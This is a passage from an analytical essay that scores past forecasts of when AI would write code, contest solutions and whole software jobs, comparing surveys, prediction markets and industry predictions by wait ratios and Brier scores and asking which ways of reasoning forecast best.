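| Billings and colleagues, December 2017 | Machines write most code | 2040 | End of 2025 at Anthropic, open for the world | +14 at Anthropic | 0.4 at Anthropic, at least 0.4 for the world |
| Warden, November 2017 | Most software jobs don't involve programming | November 2027 | Open | Open | At least 0.9 |
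| Cuban, February 2017 | Coders out of work (whole job) | February 2022 | Not yet | −4.8 or worse | At least 2.0 |
| Cuban, early 2019 | Coders out of work (whole job) | About 2039 | Not yet | Open | At least 0.4 |
| 2016 survey, mid-2016 | An AI researcher's job (whole job) | 2096 to 2140 | Not yet | Open | At least 0.1 |

A ratio of 0.5 is as bad as a ratio of 2, because both are off by a factor of two. By that measure, the 2019 survey of researchers gave the best forecast in the table, its date for a machine finding a serious vulnerability. Its date for simple Python code is among the worst, off by a factor of more than four.

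Nobody in the table gave a date for machines solving programming contest problems or changing real codebases. Most of the forecasts are about the easiest or hardest events.

The table leaves out some predictions that have dates. Cotra's was about AI transforming the economy, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected job numbers, and Frey and Osborne made theirs in 2013. The Metaculus question by Anthony about coding described rules is missing because nothing shows when people made their forecasts.

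These statements are about automated programming but have no date, so they get no score:

- **Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, July 2016:** they wanted to build an agent that wins programming competitions.
- **Wanstrath, October 2017:** "no coding at all", someday.
- **Karpathy, November 2017:** neural networks replace much human-written code "in the long run".
- **Gottschlich and colleagues, March 2018:** machine programming will take "years of hard work".
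- **A commenter on dmm's blog, May 2020:** the tool in Microsoft's demonstration will be ready "quite soon".

### Two scores worked out in full

The 2016 survey ran from 3 May to 28 June, so its midpoint was 31 May 2016. The median forecast that Grace and colleagues reported for Python was 8.2 years after that, in August 2024. OpenAI described Codex on 7 July 2021, after 5.1 years:

Ratio = 5.1 / 8.2 = 0.62

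The Metaculus question closed on 1 January 2020 with a median of 16 November 2026, which was 6.9 years away. The event happened after 1.5 years:

Ratio = 1.5 / 6.9 = 0.22

This assumes that the median describes what the crowd thought at closing. The chart on Metaculus' page ends on 31 December, the day before the question closed, which supports that assumption. But some users may have entered a forecast in 2017 and never come back to it. The site gives old forecasts less weight, but they could still make the median partly a record of earlier opinion. The ratio depends on how old we take the median to be:

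| If the median dates from | Predicted wait in years | Actual wait in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, when the question opened | 9.9 | 4.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 January 2018 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 January 2019 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 January 2020, when it closed | 6.9 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The crowd's forecast is 5.4 years off in every row. Only the ratio changes, because 5.4 years is a larger share of a short wait than of a long one.

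This is why comparing the ratios of forecasts made years apart is misleading. If the 2016 researchers had still been predicting August 2024 in October 2019, their ratio would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.36. A low ratio in 2019 therefore doesn't show that the people surveyed then were worse at forecasting, though it is reasonable to expect more of later forecasters because they have more evidence.

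### What probability did each group give to Codex?

A median says nothing about how surprised the forecasters should have been. For that we need the quartiles and a curve that passes through them. This one fits the Metaculus quartiles almost exactly:

Chance of the event within t years = 1 − 0.5^((t / 6.9)^1.16)

The 6.9 is the median wait, so the formula gives 50% at t = 6.9. The exponent 1.16 controls how widely the probability spreads. The formula gives 25% at 3.2 years and 75% at 12.5 years, which match the crowd's quartiles of March 2023 and July 2032.

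Codex arrived at t = 1.5, where the curve gives 11%. The event happened, so the Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.11)², or 0.79. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

We fit the same kind of curve to the quartiles that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the two surveys. The curves give probabilities of 38% for the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 16% for those surveyed in 2019, so their Brier scores are 0.38 and 0.71.

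Those scores are harsher than they look because the July 2021 deadline was chosen after the fact. Scoring a forecast on the day the event happens guarantees that the answer is "yes" and uses the forecaster's lowest probability for any deadline with that answer. How the event is judged matters just as much. A strict judge who dates short functions to March 2023 would say that the event had not happened by July 2021. The Brier scores would then be 0.01 for Metaculus, 0.03 for the 2019 survey and 0.14 for the 2016 survey, which reverses the order.

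It would be fairer to use deadlines fixed in advance, and the 2019 survey's one-year and five-year deadlines have passed. The median respondent gave the Python milestone an 8% chance of happening within a year, which it didn't, and a 40% chance within five years, which it did. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36. With the vulnerability and hacking milestones added, the six forecasts average 0.11, a good score helped by the easy one-year forecasts. The three five-year forecasts average 0.22, only a little better than always saying 50%.

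So the same survey scores 0.71 or 0.11 depending on which questions and deadlines we choose. A forecaster can also get a perfect score on an easy question. In 2016, respondents asked for the probability that machines could do an AI researcher's whole job within ten years gave a median answer of 0%, according to AI Impacts. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours. That forecast's Brier score is almost certainly zero, which is perfect, but it doesn't show that the respondents understood the automation of AI research better than the automation of Python programming.

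### Researchers and the crowd at the end of 2019

The 2019 researchers and the Metaculus crowd made their forecasts about short functions less than three months apart and did equally badly, each with a ratio of 0.22. The researchers' curve gives Codex a slightly higher probability, 16% against 11%, but their earlier forecasts allowed more time for the event to happen. Over the same 21 months, the Metaculus curve gives 13%. The remaining gap of three percentage points is too small to mean anything when only 34 researchers answered the question.

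This is surprising because the groups had little in common. Any advantage from the researchers' expertise or the crowd's points was too small to see here.

### Did the 2016 researchers do better than the 2019 ones?

The 2016 survey appears to beat the 2019 survey easily, with a ratio of 0.62 against 0.22. Three things make that lead doubtful.

The method of combining answers affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues preferred a method that gives medians of 2031 for the 2016 survey and 2028 for the 2019 survey. With that method, the 2016 ratio drops to 0.34, while the 2019 ratio barely changes, to 0.21. Measured in years, the 2016 researchers now do worse than the 2019 researchers, with an error of 9.9 years compared with 6.8.

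The samples were also small. Only 36 people answered the Python question in 2016 and 34 in 2019. To test whether the two sets of forecasts really differed, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly shuffled respondents between the surveys. The gap was at least as large as the real one 47% of the time, so we can't be confident that the researchers' expectations changed at all between the surveys.

The 2016 group also benefited from being surveyed three years earlier, and judging by this one milestone, that may have been its main advantage. The median answer to the year question was ten years in both surveys, which fits Alexander's suspicion that people name the same wait whatever the year. Someone who always said "ten years" would have had a ratio of 0.51 in mid-2016 and 0.18 in October 2019, and would have been exactly right in July 2011.

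Only 11 people answered the year question about Python in 2019, but all of them put the date for a 50% chance at least two years away, which was later than the actual wait of 21 months. If half of all researchers in the field had expected the event by July 2021, the chance that 11 picked at random would all give a later date is 1 in 2,048. Either the field as a whole expected simple code generation to arrive later than it did, or the people who replied were very unusual.

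In 2016, by contrast, at least five of the 17 people who were asked the year question put the 50% date within five years. If anything, those five were slightly too early. The right answer was well within the normal range of opinion in 2016, but in 2019 it was just outside the range of these 11 people's answers.

### Rescoring with other outcome dates

The ratios so far mostly use the date that seems most natural for each event. The next table rescores the forecasts whose events have happened, using the earliest and latest defensible dates. Those dates are July 2020 and March 2023 for short functions, and the latest date for an assistant in everyday use is May 2024.

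| Forecast | Ratio with earliest date | Ratio with most natural date | Ratio with latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey, vulnerability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gartner, AI co-developers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Wallner, front-end work | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2016 survey, Python | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Metaculus, programs write programs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2019 survey, Python | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Gartner's earliest date is early 2023, when, on a generous assumption, about 40% of projects had at least one person using an assistant.

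The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable, but the order in the middle depends on which dates are used. With the latest dates, the 2016 survey moves ahead of both Gartner and Wallner. Wallner's forecast, which looked like one of the best, is then off by a factor of about two, no better than the Metaculus crowd's. A strict judge could reasonably say that front-end development hadn't changed until most developers were using the tools.

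The Oak Ridge forecast about the coffee problem isn't in this table because the choice of date hardly changes its ratio. Billings and colleagues gave a deadline 22 years away, so even using September 2025, when OpenAI's system solved every ICPC problem, raises the ratio only to about 0.35.

The strictest reading of the Python milestone also requires waiting until September 2025. The 2016 ratio then becomes 1.1 and the 2019 ratio 0.8.

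### One cause behind most of the results

The 13 forecasts in the table provide much less evidence than 13 independent forecasts would. Eight of the events have happened, at least on one reading or at one company, and all eight happened because companies trained large language models on public text and code. Codex settled the three forecasts about Python and programs that write programs. Copilot, which ran on a version of Codex, settled Wallner's forecast and started the trend that settled Gartner's.

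A standard formula shows how much evidence is lost. If n forecasts have errors with the same correlation r between every pair, their average is only as informative as this many independent forecasts:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.8. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real correlation, which could easily be higher.

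If no company had decided to train a large model on code until three years later, the ranking would have been very different, even though every forecaster would have known and said the same things. Codex would have appeared in July 2024, and the 2016 researchers would have been almost exactly right. The Metaculus ratio would have been a respectable 0.7 or so. Wallner and Gartner would have looked far too optimistic, with ratios of around 2.

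The surveys' other milestones provide more independent tests, because a robot that folds laundry doesn't depend on a model trained on code. Zhang and colleagues used their fitted curves to calculate how many milestones each group had expected by the start of 2022. The 2016 researchers had expected 3.9, and two happened. The 2019 researchers had expected 1.65, and one happened. Zhang and colleagues didn't count the Python milestone as achieved. Counting it raises the totals to three and two, about what each group expected.

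Levermore (2023) used more generous rulings and a later date, and thought that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 researchers expected in text generation and coding, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. So a bad score on Python is evidence about how well people forecast programming, or perhaps just language models, but it is not a good measure of how well they forecast AI as a whole.

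### The forecasts that people remember

The surveys and Metaculus recorded every participant's answer before anyone knew what would happen. The other forecasts in the table are there because someone published, reprinted or quoted them, and people are more likely to pass on a prediction that came true.

A rough calculation shows that luck could easily produce a forecast as good as Wallner's, whose ratio is about 1.15 on the most natural date. The calculation assumes that 30 people published a date for AI changing some part of programming, that about two-thirds of them were right to within a factor of three, and that their errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About one in ten forecasts would then be within 15% of the right wait. We should expect about three that close among the 30, with a 96% chance of at least one.

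Surely more than 30 people were writing about AI and programming in 2018. Wallner may have had real insight, since he was training a network that wrote code piece by piece, but one correct date isn't enough to show whether he had insight or was lucky. That would require finding every dated prediction that he and people like him made in those years, and nobody has collected them.

People are also more likely to remember forecasts by famous people. Cuban's prediction for 2022 was wrong, but people still remember it because he is a billionaire who gives a lot of interviews. The selected forecasts are therefore probably more accurate and more dramatic than a typical prediction.

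The Metaculus record is also missing dates for the question by Anthony. If most of the forecasts on that question turned out to come from before 2020 and it resolved "yes", the crowd's record on programming would look much better, because there are so few questions.

### Which differences survive?

The firmest result is that, at the end of 2019, both researchers and the crowd expected AI to become able to write short functions much later than it did. This holds whichever date between July 2020 and March 2023 is used for when AI gained that ability, and the 11 survey answers make chance an unlikely explanation. There is no sign that either group did better than the other.

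The 2016 researchers' lead over the 2019 researchers isn't evidence of greater skill. The lead shrinks or reverses with a different method of combining the answers, and someone who answered "ten years" to every question would have shown a similar pattern.

Gartner still scores well if the outcome date shifts somewhat, provided that pilot projects count. But no survey or crowd forecast from the period covered the same event, so there's nobody to compare Gartner with. The researchers might have done just as well if someone had asked them when 40% of software projects would have an AI assistant.

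Cuban's forecast for 2022 was wrong under any interpretation, because machines still can't do a software engineer's whole job. The other forecasts about whole jobs are for dates too far off to judge yet. The error in a researcher's Python forecast is little help in predicting how accurate those will be, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for the milestones and their dates for human-level AI.

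The open rows could also stay open for some time, even if AI keeps improving quickly. In early 2026, Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people years or even decades. But it expected AI to succeed 90% of the time only at tasks that take roughly hours or days, and an employer who wants to hand over a whole job needs the higher success rate.

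The largest difference in the table is between two forecasts by the same group, and it is much larger than any gap between researchers, crowds and companies on the same event. Researchers surveyed in October 2019 were off by a factor of more than four on simple Python code but by only about 3% on finding a serious vulnerability. The second result was partly luck, since only 27 people answered that question and their quartiles ran from 2021 to 2033.

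## Did the same groups do better on forecasts made after 2020?

From mid-2021, anyone could watch a language model write a short function. The researchers surveyed in 2019 and the Metaculus crowd of January 2020 hadn't seen this, so perhaps they expected code generation too late only because they lacked this evidence. If so, similar groups should have done better afterwards. Later forecasts also concern different events, so they are a second test that doesn't depend on when OpenAI described Codex.

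### Contest problems

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level...* (2021) is about solving contest problems at the first attempt. It opened on 18 June 2021, about three weeks before the Codex results. In July 2025, the median forecast of 140 people was 5 April 2027. By October, the median was seven weeks later, although in September an OpenAI system had solved every problem from the ICPC World Finals.

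The crowd may have been slow to react. Another possible explanation is that nobody had published the score needed to settle the question, which was still open in October 2025. The question probably depends on APPS, a collection of programming problems from 2021, and laboratories have since moved on to newer tests, so a model could be good enough without a published score to show it. The question isn't scored here because these medians come from four years after it opened and can't show what people expected in 2021.

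The crowd's other forecasts about programming problems show no consistent bias. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark...* covers the easiest problems in the benchmark. For one year, the median forecast was 11.9% and the best model scored 7.08%. For a later year, Metaculus users forecast 42.5% and the best model scored 54.5%. Only six or seven people made each forecast. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) set a much higher standard. Its 489 forecasters gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning, and none won.

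Experts made a much larger error about hard contest problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in a test called LiveCodeBench Pro. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

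Progress that was expected to take five years happened almost at once, but the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the institute's post, the four leading models had each solved one problem before that, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total. A model that solves five problems out of 15 could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Even 15% is slightly above what the median expert expected for 2026, so the experts were too pessimistic, though we can't tell by how much.

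### Mathematics and knowledge tests

Few coding questions from 2021 and 2022 have a full record, so the best comparisons between groups come from other tests. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The contestants predicted the best AI score on each of four tests as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level.

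The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had thought scores that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video test, but slower on a test of whether models can recognise images altered to fool them.

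The forecasters expected MATH scores of 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A straight line between those points reaches 50.3% in about May 2025, nearly four years after the contest began. The actual score reached that level in about ten months, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.2, about the same as for the 2019 researchers and the Metaculus crowd on short functions.

Bad luck and Hypermind's software explain some of this. Google published the winning result on the day of the deadline, and the software limited how widely people could spread their probability. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high.

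The next year's forecasts were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the Metaculus crowd's were similar. The MATH result, 69.6%, was near the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was a little above the middle. He judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. So the Metaculus crowd forecast these two tests quite well a year ahead, though it did so just after a large surprise.

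The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with practised forecasters more directly. Its 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They worked in teams and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

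| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than always forecasting 50%, but, like the Codex scores, they are harsh because the thresholds come from the results. The comparison between the groups is more informative, and the experts did better on all four.

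But across all 38 resolved questions, many of them about climate technology or weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect more progress from it, which makes their forecasts more accurate in a fast-moving field like AI and less accurate in a slow one.

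The tournament question closest to programming was about when a single AI system would be able to perform very well on interview-level problems from APPS, pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Hadshar and the institute report a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Because the system would need all four abilities, these dates are weak evidence of when either group expected machines to program.

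### Changes to real codebases

At the end of 2024, a publication called the AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's scores a year later. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* says that 421 people answered between 30 November and 20 January. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the results:

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
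|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to Python projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, but they covered only a year. Some respondents also had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The respondents were also unusual. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the median researcher in 2016 expected this to take 45 years.

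They overestimated scores only on SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to everyday programming. Some argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and was puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. Flawed problems don't seem to be the reason, because the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems.

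*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That review estimates that the measurable parts of AI progress moved at about 65% of the speed described in the scenario.

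Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, was already well known for a scenario he published in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. One exception was that he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. Another reviewer graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and counted 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The reviewer graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's capabilities.

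The 2021 scenario is a weak test of coding forecasts, because the predictions that most impressed the reviewer were about the size of language models and their revenue. Still, Kokotajlo's errors seem to have changed direction. His 2021 predictions about AI's abilities were about right or slightly too cautious, but the scenario he co-wrote in 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred.

### How long a task by the end of 2026?

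METR's time horizon is the only measure of software work that very different forecasters all predicted. They forecast the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

| Source | Date | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that matches the speed of *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About 3 work weeks |
| Redwood Research, continuing METR's trend | Late 2025 | 3 hours |
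| Median expert on the institute's panel | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | April to May 2026 | 3.5 hours |

The panel's forecasts were almost out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had extrapolated the trend to reach that level in December, so continuing the trend also gave too slow a forecast.

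Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or at least five times its 80% horizon. By November, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the ratio was the same for them, their 80% horizon was at most roughly eight hours. The panel's median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

But three work weeks is 120 hours, about 15 times the estimate for November. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 120 hours in roughly another 14 months. The panel's forecast was too low and the fast scenario's was far too high, though the scenario's forecast was for 20 months ahead and the panel's for only eight.

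### How much code would AI write?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The next day Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said 20% to 30% was more likely (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming...*).

If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was badly wrong. A more generous reading is that he meant only Anthropic's. In October 2025, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this by saying it was true on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged. AI's share was probably nearer 90% if scripts that people run once and throw away are counted, but few people would have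 understood the prediction to include those.

Redwood Research expected AI to take 9 to 15 months to reach the 90% share of code that Amodei predicted. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged lines in May 2026, 14 months after his prediction. That figure is an undercount, so the true share may have been about 90%. If so, the wait was about three times as long as the four and a half months at the middle of Amodei's range. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). He must have been counting differently or rounding up.

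A forecast that is wrong by a factor of three can still look nearly right a year later if it predicted a short wait. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast a year after he made it. The writer had expected to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei was wrong mainly because he had oversimplified.

Krishna's forecast was closer for the industry as a whole in 2025. A survey of senior developers that autumn found that AI had helped with an average of 23.5% of their code, according to *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But Krishna gave no date, and he disagreed with Amodei about how much code AI would eventually write as well as when. If he meant that AI would never get far beyond 30%, he was already wrong about code at Anthropic, and probably wrong about code on GitHub as a whole by mid-2026. Microsoft's chief technology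 officer, Kevin Scott, has predicted that AI will write 95% of all code within five years, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

Even a correct forecast of the share would be a poor measure of how much work AI was doing. METR (2026) lists several reasons why a large increase in code might bring a much smaller increase in useful output. For example, AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, or write a lot of minor code worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

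### Junior programmers and whole jobs

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that an AI agent would match a good mid-level engineer that year. A question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, set a lower standard. For *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, the AI had to do everything a new graduate does, from changing the code and writing tests to discussing the requirements with managers.

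The question's creator ruled "no" on 6 January 2026. He said it felt "incredibly close", but he still didn't find it useful to give Claude Code a junior programmer's work and just review the result. One user objected that whether he found it useful wasn't part of the original criteria, and that the best AI tools were already about as good as a typical new graduate. The creator replied that the betting agreed with him. So at least by the end, the bettors weren't expecting AI programmers too early. Zuckerberg probably did expect them too early, though the word "level" is vague enough that he could dispute that.

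Forecasts about replacing all of a company's programmers can't be judged yet. *AI 2027* described full automation of coding by early 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

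Anthropic officially expected "powerful AI", able to do most remote work at the level of the best people, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance. Redwood also expected that by early 2027, AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer at an AI company a full day. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, and the share was rising quickly. Redwood's forecast for full-day tasks could easily come true on time or be a few months early, even though the same post's extrapolation of METR's tests was much too slow.

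### Late on tests, early on jobs

| Forecast | Event | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 50% on MATH | 0.2 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 33% on hard contest problems | Below 0.1 |
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | 3-hour tasks with 80% success | About 0.4 |
| Readers of the AI Digest, end of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | Above 1 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | At least 3 |
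| Amodei, March 2025 | 90% of Anthropic's code | About 3 |

Forecasters still expected progress on self-contained problems to come later than it did. The error was smaller when they had just seen a surprising result and were forecasting only a year ahead, as the Metaculus crowd was in 2022 and the AI Digest's readers were at the end of 2024. But the expert panel made the same error four years after Codex. Researchers in the 2022 survey also expected several language tasks to take years, only months before ChatGPT was released.

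Forecasts about repairs to real codebases and the share of code written by AI were too high, unlike those about tests. Mostly different people made the two kinds of forecast, so the contrast doesn't establish that people underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it at work. Those who expected too much had usually begun the year believing that AI would soon transform the world, and several ran companies that sell it. Nobody seems to have asked a broad panel of experts in March 2025 how much of Anthropic's code AI would write a year later, and such a panel might well have guessed too low.

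The time horizon is the best evidence on this, because both kinds of forecaster predicted it, and one kind guessed too high while the other guessed too low. That suggests the direction of the error depends at least partly on who is forecasting, not just on the kind of programming.

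## Which ways of reasoning came closest?

The researchers surveyed in 2019 made one of the best dated forecasts about programming and one of the worst, so who made a forecast is a poor guide to whether to trust it. The reasoning behind it might be a better guide. Most forecasters reasoned in one of five ways: they extended a measured trend, named an obstacle that had to be overcome first, split the job into tasks, looked at past failures, or went by how hard the job felt.

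### Most forecasters gave no reason

Six of the 13 dated forecasts come from surveys and Metaculus, whose published results give dates and probabilities without reasons. Gartner described what an AI co-developer would do, but did not explain why it expected 40% of new projects to have one by 2022. Billings and colleagues, Warden, and Wallner explained why they expected change, but none showed how their reasons led to the year they forecast.

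Forecasts of AI in general are no better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that experts and non-experts had predicted much the same dates. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how each person arrived at the prediction for one recording whether the person was an expert.

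The mistake undermines their conclusion about experts, but the column still shows what the predictions were based on. It labels 62 of the 95 predictions "expert authority", which seems to mean that an expert offered an unexplained intuition or that someone else relied on what experts thought. So about two-thirds of the dated predictions rested on judgments that nobody could inspect.

### Continuing a measured trend

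A series of past measurements reflects everything that has driven progress so far, including causes the forecaster doesn't know about. Someone extending a curve of chip prices, for example, doesn't need to know how engineers will make the next chip. Other people can also check the calculation, which they can't do with an intuition.

General research on forecasting favours this method. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods best predicted when something would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the study checked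 310 forecasts and a 2012 extension checked 1,055.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait, so an event forecast to happen in ten years had to happen in seven to 13. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), and expert forecasts 16% (10 of 61).

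That gap may reflect the source documents as much as the forecasting methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) also finds both studies' comparisons with random guessing unconvincing, although he commissioned the second study himself.

Brundage explained the reasoning behind his AI forecasts for 2017, which allows a small comparison within the field. The three he made by extending graphs of Atari scores have an average Brier score of 0.12. Three others, on speech recognition, a particularly difficult Atari game and the transfer of skills between tasks, average 0.45. He blamed the poor results on trusting a few optimistic experts and on a vague sense that a subject was "hot". Six forecasts is a very small sample, and a single Atari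 result settled two of the successful ones.

Extending past trends had the best general record as a forecasting method, but it was of little use for programming before 2021, mainly because no standard test of writing code from descriptions had several years of results. Forecasters could instead extend the progress of search methods, but these were limited to programs of about a dozen lines, which implied an absurdly long wait. They could also extend the fall in language models' prediction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be before a model could write a working function.

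Extrapolation has done reasonably well on the tests now available. Redwood Research's extrapolation of METR's trend underestimated progress in 2026, but it came about as close as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which had several more months of evidence.

### Naming the obstacle

Progress in other areas is no reason to expect a result soon if it requires solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Gottschlich and colleagues made the best argument of this kind in 2018. They named the unsolved problems in machine programming and thought it would take years of hard work.

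One way of reasoning started from the size of the search. Suppose each line of a program has 100 plausible options. There are then 100¹², or 10²⁴, possible 12-line programs, and each additional line multiplies the number by 100. If computers double in speed every two years, they take about 13 years to become 100 times as fast, so brute-force search would gain one line every 13 years.

Another problem was understanding what the user wants. Gottschlich and colleagues gave the example of asking for a list of machine-learning researchers. A person would know to search the internet, include people in universities and companies, and look at their publications, but a programmer has to spell all of this out for a computer. They warned that describing anything complex in enough detail "quickly becomes just programming by another name".

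Both arguments were sound for the methods they described. But a language model writes one piece at a time instead of searching through all the programs of a given length. If it gets each line right 90% of the time, it writes a correct 12-line program 28% of the time. At 99% per line, it succeeds 89% of the time. Longer programs are still harder, but better training raises the success rate on every line. The same training also weakened the other obstacle by teaching models much of the background that people leave out of a request.

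Gottschlich and colleagues came quite close to seeing this. They thought one of the most promising ideas was to have a network learn which programs were likely, given the user's goal. They expected the network to narrow the choices for an ordinary search, as DeepCoder did. The evidence supported them, since in 2018 search methods still tended to beat neural networks at writing programs with complicated control structure, such as loops and branches.

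The third obstacle, correctness, was never overcome. Some synthesizers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but Codex came with no such guarantee and usually failed on its first attempt. GitHub sold Copilot anyway, because programmers could easily ignore bad suggestions. Correctness matters much more when a machine does the whole job, since there may be nobody reading every line. A forecaster who relied on this obstacle would therefore have been wrong about assistants but might still be right to expect a long wait for full automation.

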